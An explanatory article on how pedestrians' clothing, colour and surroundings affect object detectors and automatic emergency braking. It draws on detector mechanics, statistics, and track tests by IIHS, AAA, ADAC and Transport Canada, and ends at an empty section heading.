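# How clothing, colour and context affect what vision systems detect

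## How a vision system finds a person, and what a superficial change is

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that locates things in an image and assigns each to a class such as "person" or "car". A detector is software that takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Surveillance cameras, robots and cars use detectors. In cars, their most visible use is pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), which brakes automatically to avoid hitting a person.

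A superficial change alters an object's colour, texture, clothing or surroundings without changing what the object is. For example, the same person looks different in a raincoat, in a carnival costume or against an unusual background. Such changes can make a detector fail, although track tests with differently dressed mannequins have given conflicting results on how much they affect braking. The steps between the camera and the brakes explain why clothing can make a difference.

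### From pixels to boxes

Early detectors slid a window across the image at several sizes and checked each position for features that engineers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Janai, Güney and colleagues, 2017) describes how neural networks replaced these with features learned from large sets of labelled images, until all the leading detectors worked this way. Accuracy rose sharply, but engineers no longer choose which properties of a person the detector relies on.

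*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes every part of SMIRK, a PAEB system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar picks up an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. The detector divides the image into a grid of cells. Each cell proposes boxes around possible objects, with a confidence score for each box, and the network also predicts a class for the contents. Several boxes often land on the same person, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it. The software then discards every box whose score is below a chosen threshold. In SMIRK, a remaining box must still pass two checks before the car brakes, one of which rejects images too unlike the training data. This check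 is meant to stop the car from braking for objects that are not people, but in principle it could also reject a person in very unusual clothes.

The detector learns its rule from examples. People usually draw the boxes by hand, but in SMIRK the simulator supplies them. Each training image comes with a text file containing one row of five numbers per object: the class, the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, and the box's width and height. During training, the network predicts boxes, a formula measures how far they are from the labelled ones, and an optimiser makes small changes to the network's parameters (about 7.5 million in SMIRK) to reduce the error. SMIRK's training went through the whole training set ten times.

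You can't tell from those five numbers why the system detected a person in the box. In training, it can learn to use anything in the pixels that helps it reproduce the labels, including shoulders and legs but also denim or the kerb under the feet.

Although the confidence score looks like a probability, boxes with a score of 0.62 are not necessarily correct 62% of the time. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile robot, therefore includes a plan to compare scores with the share of boxes that turn out to be correct before interpreting them.

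### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

To evaluate a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the labelled ones. They usually divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and count the boxes as a match if this ratio is at least 0.5. A labelled pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, and a box without a matching pedestrian is a false alarm. This rule is a little crude. Borg and colleagues show a box that counts as a false alarm because it encloses only part of a pedestrian, even though braking would have been right.

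The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector misses. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. If an image set contains 100 labelled pedestrians and a detector finds 90 of them but also raises 30 false alarms, its miss rate is 10% and its precision is 90/120, or 75%.

Both numbers hold for one threshold only. Lowering the threshold lets more boxes through, which finds more people but usually adds false alarms. Average precision removes this dependence by varying the threshold over its whole range. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) defines it for a single class as the area under the curve of precision against the share of pedestrians found. Pedestrian researchers often prefer the log-average miss rate. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) describe this as the geometric mean of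 the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels, from one per hundred images to one per image. They also criticise the usual selection of test pedestrians because it can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car, where a miss matters far more than in a distant crowd.

A car's detector, however, runs at one threshold, and average precision, which averages over many thresholds, can hide changes at that one. Suppose some change lowered every score in a test set by the same amount, for correct and false boxes alike. The ranking of the boxes would not change, so average precision would stay the same, but the detector would miss more people at the car's fixed threshold.

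How much they go up differs enormously between detectors. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on images from 31 European cities with 194,909 labelled pedestrians and reported miss rates at four thresholds. Three of the pedestrian detectors gave these figures:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
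| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |

The first column makes all three detectors look better than they are, because at a threshold of 0 every guess counts, however low its score. The change from 0.5 to 0.75 is more informative. Taking 0.25 off every score has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.25, so if a change of clothes lowered every pedestrian's score by 0.25, ALFNet would miss about 17 more people in every 100, and Cascade R-CNN fewer than 3 more. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it shows only that the harm from a given loss of score depends on how many people already scored close to the threshold.

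Setting the threshold very low would make cars brake unnecessarily. In their hazard analysis for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues noted that a driver can still brake when the system misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract a sudden and needless emergency stop. They allowed one false alarm per thousand images, which gave them a threshold of 0.448.

### When a small loss of score becomes a missed person

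Take a pedestrian in a grey coat whose box scores 0.62. The same pedestrian, in the same place, puts on a jacket that the detector handles less well, and the score drops to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5 the first box survives and the second disappears. The rest of the system does not receive a weaker hint of a person; it receives nothing. (At SMIRK's 0.448 the second box would have scraped through.)

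Missing a person in one frame rarely determines whether the system finds them, because a camera delivers many frames a second and most systems link them with a tracker. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard scheme, in which the tracker predicts where each known object should be in the new frame and matches the new boxes to those predictions. The tracker confirms a new object only after it has appeared in a minimum number of frames, which filters out brief false alarms. Some trackers require those frames to be consecutive, while others, like the one for racing cars in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), require a minimum number of detections within a set number of recent cycles.

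Suppose a tracker needs 3 detections in 5 frames, and each frame succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others. The chance of confirming the person is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

This gives 99% at $p = 0.9$, 94% at $p = 0.8$ and 16% at $p = 0.3$. The tracker compensates almost completely for a mild weakness in the detector but makes a severe one worse.

Treating the frames as independent simplifies the calculation, but a jacket stays the same from frame to frame, so if it causes a miss now, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, all five frames succeed or fail together, and the chances of confirmation are 90% and 30%. Real cases presumably lie between this extreme and full independence.

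Yang and colleagues also describe trackers, including ByteTrack, that use low-scoring boxes. Such a tracker could attach the 0.45 box to a person it was already following. But many trackers require a higher score to start a track than to continue one, so this helps least with someone who has just come into view.

Late confirmation also delays braking. At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 m each second, so every 0.1 s of delay adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms an object only after half a second and five successful matches. A car using that rule at 40 km/h would travel 5.6 m before it confirmed a pedestrian. For comparison, Feifel and colleagues estimate that an automatic stop from 30 km/h takes 22 m, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.3 and 0.4 s of processing. The car covers more than 3 m of that distance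 during processing.

### Colour, texture, outline and surroundings

"Different clothes" covers several changes that experiments can separate, and a detector may be sensitive to one and indifferent to another.

A change of colour leaves pattern and form the same, as when a black coat is replaced by the same coat in white. Developers already train their systems to handle some colour changes. Feifel and colleagues, like many others, randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of their training images. But these edits affect the whole image and do not change the colour of a person's coat separately from everything else.

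Texture is the surface pattern, such as stripes, checks, fur or a leaf print. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image classifiers label as an elephant. Reflective safety strips are hard to class as either colour or texture. They are retroreflective, which means they send light back towards its source, so a band that is dull silver by day becomes a bright pattern in headlamps.

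Hats, rucksacks and costumes alter a person's outline, which makes them harder to call superficial changes. An inflatable dinosaur costume leaves the wearer unchanged but hides most of the visible evidence of a person. Even without costumes, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people more often when their legs were parallel, their elbows were straight or they were seen from the side. They also found that hidden lower-body joints hurt detection more than a hidden head or upper body. A floor-length coat might have a similar effect, though they did not study clothing.

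The last kind of change is to the person's surroundings, such as a pedestrian standing on a beach instead of a pavement. Surroundings also interact with colour, because a dark green coat contrasts less with a hedge than with a white wall. Ordinary clothes can combine several kinds of change. A firefighter's jacket differs from a cardigan in colour, pattern and bulk, so a failure to detect someone wearing the jacket alone doesn't show which property caused it.

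Patterns designed on purpose to defeat detectors also exist, but the subject here is ordinary appearance.

### Coverage, shift and shortcuts

Training coverage is the range of appearances in the training images, compared with the range the system encounters in use. A set of street photographs from July, for instance, contains many T-shirts but hardly any winter coats. SMIRK's simulator had eight human figures, and the developers trained the detector on just three: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a suit. They kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final check. They also required the system to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", so the detector had to apply what it had learned to figures that were not in its training images.

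A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. The detector trained on the July photographs faces one when it is used in January. Training on more varied images, such as adding ski resort pictures to the July set, can make the shift harmless.

A core cue is a visual feature of the object itself, such as the shape of a person's body. Which cues are core depends on the task. In *DDB* (2025), a model has to sort celebrity photographs into blond and not blond, so hair colour is the core cue. For finding pedestrians, hair colour is irrelevant.

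The same collection contains a spurious correlation, a link between a label and another feature that holds in the training data but not in general. Most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so long hair is correlated with the label "blond" even though hair length doesn't determine hair colour. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as features typically linked to labels in this way. Superficial changes alter much the same features.

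A model that bases its decision on a link of this kind has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test images but fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues recount the standard example of a classifier that recognises cows well on grass but fails when the cow is on a beach. Test images from the same source as the training images will not expose the shortcut, because their cows also stand on grass.

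A detector might lose a person after a change of clothes or background for three reasons. The training images may have included too few people who looked like that, in which case more varied images should fix the problem. The model may have learned to rely on cues that usually appear with people, so it fails when those cues are missing, even if the person's body is in plain view. Or the problem may lie outside the model, with a camera that records the person poorly and tests that miss the weakness because they use a mannequin in standard clothes.

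## Braking tests with differently dressed pedestrians

The most direct way to find out whether a pedestrian's clothing affects a car's automatic braking is to test it on a track. Testers send a mannequin across the road, drive a car towards it at a set speed, and record when the car warns the driver, when it brakes and how fast it is still going if it hits the mannequin. Then they repeat the test with the mannequin in different clothes. They can't see the detector's scores, so they can't tell whether it missed the mannequin or found it too late for the car to react.

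Most of these tests took place at night. Kidd and Spivey (2025) note in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* that nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) cuts the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. People therefore rely on reflective clothing in the conditions where automatic braking is weakest.

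### Reflective clothing on a dark road

Kidd and Spivey ran their tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates car safety. They used three small SUVs from model year 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three detect pedestrians with cameras, and two also have radar. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a pedestrian crossing.

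The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothes
- white clothes
- black clothes with a highly retroreflective running jacket
- black clothes with retroreflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and joints

The strips follow a pattern that helps human drivers recognise the movement of a walking person. Road workers' clothes have a similar pattern, though usually on bright orange or yellow fabric.

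The testers also varied the street lighting (none, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that the US Federal Highway Administration recommends for crossings) and the side of the road from which the mannequin crossed. This gave 24 conditions with low beams, and the testers added two with high beams and the black outfit. They ran each condition up to three times, stopping after two runs if both gave the same clear result, either almost no slowing or almost a full stop.

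The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The CR-V did so in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of its 59 and the Forester in just one of its 53. Although the Honda and the Mazda had similar collision rates, they behaved differently. The Mazda lost 41% of its speed on average and the Honda 22%, so the Mazda more often braked but too late. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each outfit with low beams:

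| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
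| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the unlit road the CR-V didn't slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show an effect of clothing. In the runs lit to 20 lux, it lost 39% of its speed for a mannequin in black and none for the same mannequin in either reflective outfit. The Mazda lost 84% of its speed at 20 lux for plain black clothes and none once the testers had added the reflective strips. Because nothing else about the outfit had changed, this is the clearest evidence in the study that a superficial change can stop a car from braking.

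No outfit was safest for every car and every level of light. The jacket improved the Mazda's braking on the unlit road, where the car lost 53% of its speed instead of 30%, but worsened it at 20 lux, where the figure fell from 84% to 62%. White clothes greatly improved the Honda's braking, but only on a lit crossing.

Each percentage combines both crossing directions, which under the stopping rule means about four to six runs, so the percentages are less exact than they look. Kidd and Spivey gave only descriptive statistics because they had so few cars and the cars differed so much. It would be risky to draw conclusions from the CR-V doing better for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20.

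The Forester's one collision may also have been worse than the published description. IIHS wrote that the car still slowed by more than 80% in that run, but Kidd and Spivey report an average speed reduction of 98% over its 53 runs. If the other 52 were full stops, a reduction of 82% in the failed run would put the average at 99.7%. The average would round to 98% only if the car lost no more than about 20% of its speed in the failed run. The 82% in the table is probably the average of five runs, with four full stops and one reduction of about 10%. The Forester still had by far the best record of the three cars.

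Before this study, IIHS had rated the Forester "superior" and the CR-V "advanced" for pedestrian braking at night, using mannequins in black shirts and blue trousers. It had not rated the CX-5. Clothing can't fully explain the CR-V's poor results, because with low beams it also did badly when the mannequin wore plain black. With high beams and no street lighting, the CR-V slowed by 40% for the black outfit and the CX-5 by 68%.

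In Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025), a Mazda spokeswoman said the company's engineers were already using the study's results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda described the tests as "non-standard" and promised to analyse them closely for future models. Neither company explained in its statement why the cars had failed to brake. Kidd couldn't explain it either, but he pointed out that the Forester had shown that the problem could be solved. He also advised pedestrians to keep wearing reflective strips, since human drivers see them well.

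### Real work clothes

Kidd and Spivey left open whether the strips would do the same harm on the bright fabric that road workers wear. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, tested this with four cars: a 2024 Honda Accord, a 2025 Toyota Camry, a 2025 Chevrolet Malibu and a 2025 Tesla Model 3. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) compares the test mannequin's standard, non-reflective clothes with a fluorescent shirt and trousers that have retroreflective material and meet Class 3 of the American standard for high-visibility clothing.

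Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing at walking pace. At night the cars used low beams, and there was no street lighting. The driver kept a steady foot on the accelerator until the car gave a warning, released the pedal within half a second and never touched the brake. There were five valid runs for each combination of clothes and time of day. These are the night results:

| Car | Braked, standard clothes | Braked, high-visibility | Avoided, standard clothes | Avoided, high-visibility |
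|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 3/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 4/5 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| All four | 17/20 | 15/20 | 12/20 | 13/20 |

The cars avoided 13 out of 20 collisions when the mannequin wore work clothes, compared with 12 when it did not, so in total the clothes did no harm and may have helped slightly. But the Accord stopped responding altogether. It gave no warning, never braked and hit the mannequin five times at about 40 km/h. Gains by the Malibu and the Model 3 more than offset this in the total, but they do not protect a road worker in front of an Accord.

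The distances AAA recorded are more informative than the collision counts. The Camry began to brake on average 13.02 m from the mannequin in standard clothes and 13.01 m from it in work clothes, so the outfit made practically no difference for this car. The Malibu's results are harder to interpret. When it gave a warning at all, it did so about 3.5 m earlier for the work clothes, but it didn't start braking any earlier.

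In 2019, AAA ran the same night test on older versions of the same four models. All of them hit the mannequin at full speed in every run, and none gave a warning. By that measure the newer cars have improved a lot, although the Accord's improvement disappeared when the mannequin wore different clothes.

### What five runs can prove

Could the Accord's result be bad luck? Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if clothing makes no difference. The Accord avoided the mannequin twice in ten night runs, both times in standard clothes. If those two successes had fallen at random among the ten runs, the chance of both landing in the five with standard clothes would be

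$$P = \frac{\binom{5}{2}}{\binom{10}{2}} = \frac{10}{45} \approx 0.22.$$

Counting the equally uneven split in the other direction doubles this to 0.44, far above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance. The evidence from braking is slightly stronger. The Accord braked in three runs, all in the standard-clothes group, and the probability of that happening by chance is 10/120, or 0.17 when doubled. The Malibu's improvement from one avoided collision to three is not significant either, at 0.52.

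With five runs per outfit, the numbers of avoided collisions must differ by at least four to be significant at the usual 0.05 level (4/5 against 0/5 gives p = 0.048). The Accord avoided only two collisions when the pedestrian wore standard clothes, so even zero with work clothes would not have been a significant drop. Ten runs per outfit would have been enough to show a significant difference in braking if the Accord had braked at the same rates (6/10 against 0/10 gives p = 0.011).

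The work clothes may still have made the car less likely to brake. Five failures in five runs are consistent with a car that never brakes for work clothes, but they would also not be very surprising if the car braked 45% of the time. AAA tested the standard clothes first and the work clothes afterwards, so anything else that changed in between could have contributed to the failures. Five runs with one car also provide little information about how much Accords vary.

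Kidd and Spivey's tests make AAA's result easier to believe. Their CR-V, from the same manufacturer, didn't slow in any run with a reflective outfit. The stopping rule implies about 24 such runs, 16 of them on lit crossings, where the car did slow for other clothes. The car models and clothes were different, so the runs can't simply be pooled with AAA's, but chance alone is unlikely to explain both results.

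### Vests, work clothes and school bags

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of six more cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra (ecomento, *ADAC-Studie*, 2026). The testers first found the highest speed at which each car avoided a mannequin without high-visibility clothing, then used that speed for the other outfits.

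All six cars avoided an adult mannequin in an ordinary safety vest. When the testers dressed it in the standardised work clothes that builders, police and rescue crews wear, almost all the cars failed to detect it or detected it much too late to brake. Every car detected a child mannequin in dark clothes, but almost every car failed to detect it when it wore reflective clothes and a school bag.

The CLA was the only car that coped with the child in reflective clothes. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that it still had trouble with the work clothes, sometimes warning late or braking too weakly to prevent a collision. Some of the six cars used only cameras and others used cameras and radar, so the results don't suggest that one type of sensor is responsible.

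The vest result shows that reflective material doesn't always stop these cars from braking, so its amount or position must matter. ADAC's experts suspect that strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, cause the problem, the club's spokesman said in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. Kidd and Spivey's strips, which ran along the limbs, fit this explanation, but ADAC didn't establish the cause. The child's results are harder to interpret because the testers added a school bag along with the reflective clothes, and the bag also changed the child's outline.

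Each car was tested at its own speed, so the results can't be used to rank the six models. The cars also didn't break any rules. Germany has required PAEB in newly registered cars since July 2026, but the law doesn't require it to work for this kind of clothing, and Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars, doesn't vary pedestrians' clothes in its tests. ADAC wants manufacturers to fix the problem, with software updates where possible. Like Kidd, it still recommends reflective clothing, because it expects the benefit of being visible to drivers to outweigh the risk that the braking system fails.

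### Colour and outline in daylight

In AAA's daytime runs, the Accord, Camry and Malibu avoided the mannequin every time, in both standard and high-visibility clothes. The Accord, which never responded to the mannequin in high-visibility clothes at night, began to brake by day at an average of 11.45 m for standard clothes and 11.52 m for high-visibility ones. So the fluorescent fabric alone can't have stopped the car from detecting the mannequin. The problem with high-visibility clothes appeared only in the dark, when headlamps lit up the retroreflective material and the car was already struggling to detect the mannequin in ordinary clothes.

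In daylight, the Tesla warned the driver in all ten runs, but it braked automatically only for the high-visibility work clothes, in all five runs. It never braked automatically for the mannequin in standard clothes, but it still avoided three collisions because the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. According to AAA, this slowing was enough because the warning came slightly earlier for standard clothes. That doesn't explain the other two runs, in which the Tesla hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h. The difference in automatic braking is the only statistically significant effect of clothing in AAA's results (Fisher's test, $p \approx 0.008$), and it favours the high-visibility clothes.

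Transport Canada, the Canadian government's transport department, and its contractor PMG Technologies tested a much wider range of clothing than AAA, whose day tests compared only two outfits. They ran over 1,000 track tests with 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021 and published the results in 2023. They did the study because Canadians wear bulky coats and hats for months in winter, when the ground behind them is often white. The testers dressed adult and child mannequins in hats and jackets of several colours, and added backpacks and an umbrella. They also tested some cars with snow behind the mannequins.

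They concluded that the colour of clothing had no significant effect on detection, but that the mannequin's outline and its contrast with the background did matter. They compared average warning times and counts of avoided collisions, so "significant" seems to be a judgement about the size of the effect rather than the result of a statistical test. Despite the large total, each car went through only some of the variations, and the clothing results come from six cars, usually with five runs per outfit.

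The evidence on colour is fairly good for the adult mannequin. Four cars were tested with the mannequin wearing a hat and either a light or a dark jacket. With both jackets, two of the cars did at least as well as they had with the standard mannequin, while the other two warned later and hit the mannequin more often. The results depended much more on the car than on the shade of the jacket, as one would expect if colour mattered little and the extra bulk of a hat and jacket affected some detectors.

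The conclusion of "no significant effect" summarises mixed results, and the results for the child mannequin's jackets fit it less well. When the child wore a hat and pink jacket, three cars warned within 0.03 seconds of their usual time. With a hat and blue jacket, two of those cars warned later and had more collisions, while the third did better than with the standard mannequin. If the jackets differed only in colour, the blue may have helped one car and hindered the other two, though the differences may also be noise.

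All five cars tested with an adult mannequin carrying a bag and umbrella and wearing a hat and dark jacket avoided fewer collisions than with the standard mannequin. Three of them hit it so hard that the testers lowered the speed by 5 km/h. Without the umbrella, two of three cars still avoided every collision. The third avoided none in five runs, although it warned earlier than it had for the standard mannequin. Transport Canada used the timing of the warning to measure detection, but this car's runs show that the measure can mislead, because an early warning doesn't guarantee that the car will brake.

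Transport Canada's discussion also ranks the child's backpack among the most harmful changes. The results section, however, reports that four of the five cars avoided *more* collisions when the child wore a hat, blue jacket and bag, even though they warned later. "More" is probably a mistake for "fewer". The fifth car avoided the child only once in six runs.

Four of five cars hit the adult mannequin more often when there was snow behind it, and three of four hit the child mannequin more often. The testers kept the track surface good for braking, so slipperiness didn't cause the extra collisions. The usual mannequin wears a black shirt and blue trousers, which should stand out better to a human eye against snow than against asphalt. If contrast explains the extra collisions, then higher contrast doesn't always help cars avoid pedestrians.

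Transport Canada's choice of test speeds also made any harmful effect of clothing on braking easier to find. For each car, the testers looked for the highest speed at which it avoided the standard mannequin five times in at most seven tries, and ran the clothing tests at that speed. A car that avoids the mannequin 70% of the time at some speed has a 65% chance of passing this trial. In five more runs at the same speed, it would hit the mannequin 1.5 times on average, even in the same clothes. A few extra collisions in a new outfit are therefore weak evidence that the outfit matters, but such a car would be very unlikely to hit the mannequin in all five runs by chance.

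### Which findings really conflict

The four tests changed different things under different light:

| Test | Light | Colour | Reflective material | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd and Spivey | night | black or white | jacket, or strips on limbs | slightly, with the jacket |
| AAA | day and night | standard or fluorescent | on shirt and trousers | little change |
| ADAC | night | dark or high-visibility | vest, work clothes or child's clothes | school bag on the child |
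| Transport Canada (clothing) | day | light, dark, pink or blue jackets | not varied | hat, jacket, bag, umbrella |

Transport Canada's finding on colour is consistent with the failures with reflective clothing at night, because changing a jacket's colour doesn't make it retroreflective. AAA's daytime result also agrees with Transport Canada's, since fluorescent clothes are an extreme change of colour and did no harm.

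At 10 lux, the CR-V cut its speed by 95% for a mannequin in white clothes but by only 9% for one in black. This doesn't contradict the daytime results, because at night white fabric also makes the mannequin much brighter. But the daytime finding that colour has no significant effect can't be assumed to hold on a dark road. Nor does white clothing always help in the dark, since the Mazda did much worse with white than with black at 20 lux.

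AAA's and ADAC's results conflict on work clothes at night. Three of AAA's four cars did at least as well with work clothes as with standard clothes, while almost all of ADAC's six failed with them. Both clubs used an adult mannequin and clothes made to an official standard, so a difference between coloured and reflective clothes can't explain the conflict.

Test speed may explain part of the difference between the AAA and ADAC results. AAA ran every car at 40 km/h, a speed at which the Camry could stop with more than a metre to spare. ADAC tested each car at the highest speed it could manage, so a slightly later detection would be enough to cause a collision. Choosing the speed that way can produce extra failures by chance, much as in Transport Canada's tests. But it can't easily explain ADAC's whole result, because all six cars still avoided the mannequin in a vest at the same speeds.

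The cars and the clothes differed too. American and European work clothes may have reflective bands in different places, and if ADAC is right about strips near the ground, small differences in placement could matter. Testing AAA's four cars and ADAC's six with both sets of clothes, at several speeds and with at least ten runs each, would show which of these explanations is right.

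## The explanation from missing training examples

The track tests show that some cars brake less reliably for some outfits, but not why. The simplest explanation is that too few people in the training images wore similar outfits. If nobody in those images wears reflective strips at night, training never corrects a detector for missing people who do. The detector will then find them on the road only if the rule it learned from other clothes happens to work for reflective strips too.

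Several of the track results fit this explanation. The cars ADAC tested coped with ordinary safety vests, which are presumably common in European street images, but mostly not with full work clothes, which are rarer. The Accord AAA tested braked for high-visibility clothes by day but not at night. This also fits if the training images included too few of these clothes at night, since a training set can contain thousands of road workers but hardly any whose reflective strips shine in headlamps. The manufacturers haven't published the training images for these cars, so outsiders can't check.

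If the explanation is right, developers can fix the problem by collecting and labelling images of the missing appearances, then retraining the system. Companies that build self-driving cars have worked on this assumption for over a decade.

### Children in costume

In October 2015 Google invited employees to bring their costumed children to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Staff from its self-driving car project, which became Waymo a year later, asked the children to "hang out around our parked cars" to give the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children, according to Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015).

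The costumes were unusual in more than colour. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) mentions a child inside a stack of painted cardboard boxes and a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs. Google's software sorted every object into one of four classes (pedestrian, cycle, vehicle or other) and used the class to predict how the object would move. It therefore had to classify a child in a tall pointed hat as a pedestrian, not as a go-kart with an antenna. Costumes can also change how children move, as Autoblog's *Halloween provides teachable moments for self-driving cars* points out.

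Ordinary driving would have supplied few examples of children in costume. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) reports that the cars covered 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week. That averages roughly 1,400 to 2,100 miles a day, and Halloween comes once a year. An afternoon with a few dozen children was an easy way to collect more examples, although a child beside a parked car looks different from one crossing a dark street 40 m ahead. Google's post gives no figures on whether the cars recognised costumed children any better afterwards.

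In a Halloween post from 2019, Waymo wrote that it was teaching its system to detect pedestrians "in their many appearances", using 10 million miles of driving on public roads. The post includes video that one of its cars recorded in Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. Waymo wrote that when a car encounters, for example, a group in dinosaur costumes dancing on a corner, the system recognises that the scene is unusual and the car proceeds more cautiously.

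This fallback matters because it doesn't need the right label, though the system must still detect that something is there. Lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to solid objects whatever they look like, helps Waymo's cars do this. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, instead rejects images too unlike its training data, and then the car doesn't brake. Both rules make sense, since a robotaxi loses only a few seconds by slowing down for an unfamiliar object, while SMIRK's only possible response is an emergency stop. But the same gap in the training data can be harmless in one car and dangerous in another.

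By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, but the company still used simulation to cover rare scenes. Waymo (2026) announced a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar data for such scenes, including a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The company described some of the rare events it simulates as "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality". Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the simulated worlds are for training, while Waymo's own post also stresses their use as a safety benchmark. If testing on a simulated T-rex reveals a gap in coverage, the system still needs training to fill it.

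Other operators talk about rare scenes in general. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), a vice president of Zoox, whose vehicle has no controls for a human driver, said the company had to rely on simulation and data "rather than just driving a lot of miles". Motional's *Keeping Focus* presents the oddity of Las Vegas as an advantage for testing. Halloween 2026 brought mostly publicity. Schwartz's *Waymos Dressing Up For Halloween As Pumpkins* (2026) showed a Waymo car in a pumpkin outfit, and NDTV's *Tesla Marks Halloween With Cybercab Taking Skeletons For A Ride* (2026) covered a Tesla with skeletons as passengers. None of these statements includes a detection rate for people in costume.

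### The arithmetic of rare clothes

Why would so many miles not be enough? Suppose 1 person in 50,000 wears a certain look, such as a beekeeper's suit. Among 100,000 labelled people, the expected number of beekeepers is two. The probability that there are none at all is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

That seems tolerable for one look, but many looks are rare. If 300 of them are equally rare, about 40 will be missing from the dataset, and another 81 or so will appear only once.

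Each of the 40 missing looks is very rare, but together the people who wear them make up about 1 in 1,200 of the population. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day would meet at least one of these people on more than half of all days.

Collecting more data helps a great deal with looks of a given rarity and much less with rarer ones. This table gives the expected number of missing looks out of 300:

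| Labelled people | Each worn by 1 in 50,000 | Each worn by 1 in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 41 | 246 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 41 |

The calculation assumes that every labelled person is a new, randomly chosen one, so it greatly overestimates how many looks real datasets cover. Video shows the same people repeatedly. The Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, which Dollár, Wojek and colleagues introduced in *Pedestrian Detection: A Benchmark* (2009), has about 350,000 boxes but only about 2,300 different pedestrians. With 2,300 people, more than 285 of the 300 looks in the middle column would be missing.

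Rare looks also cluster at particular times and places. Almost everyone who wears a vampire costume in the street does so in the same week, so a dataset recorded in spring will contain practically none of them, however large it is. For such looks, it makes more sense to choose when and where to record than to record more.

### What pedestrian datasets record

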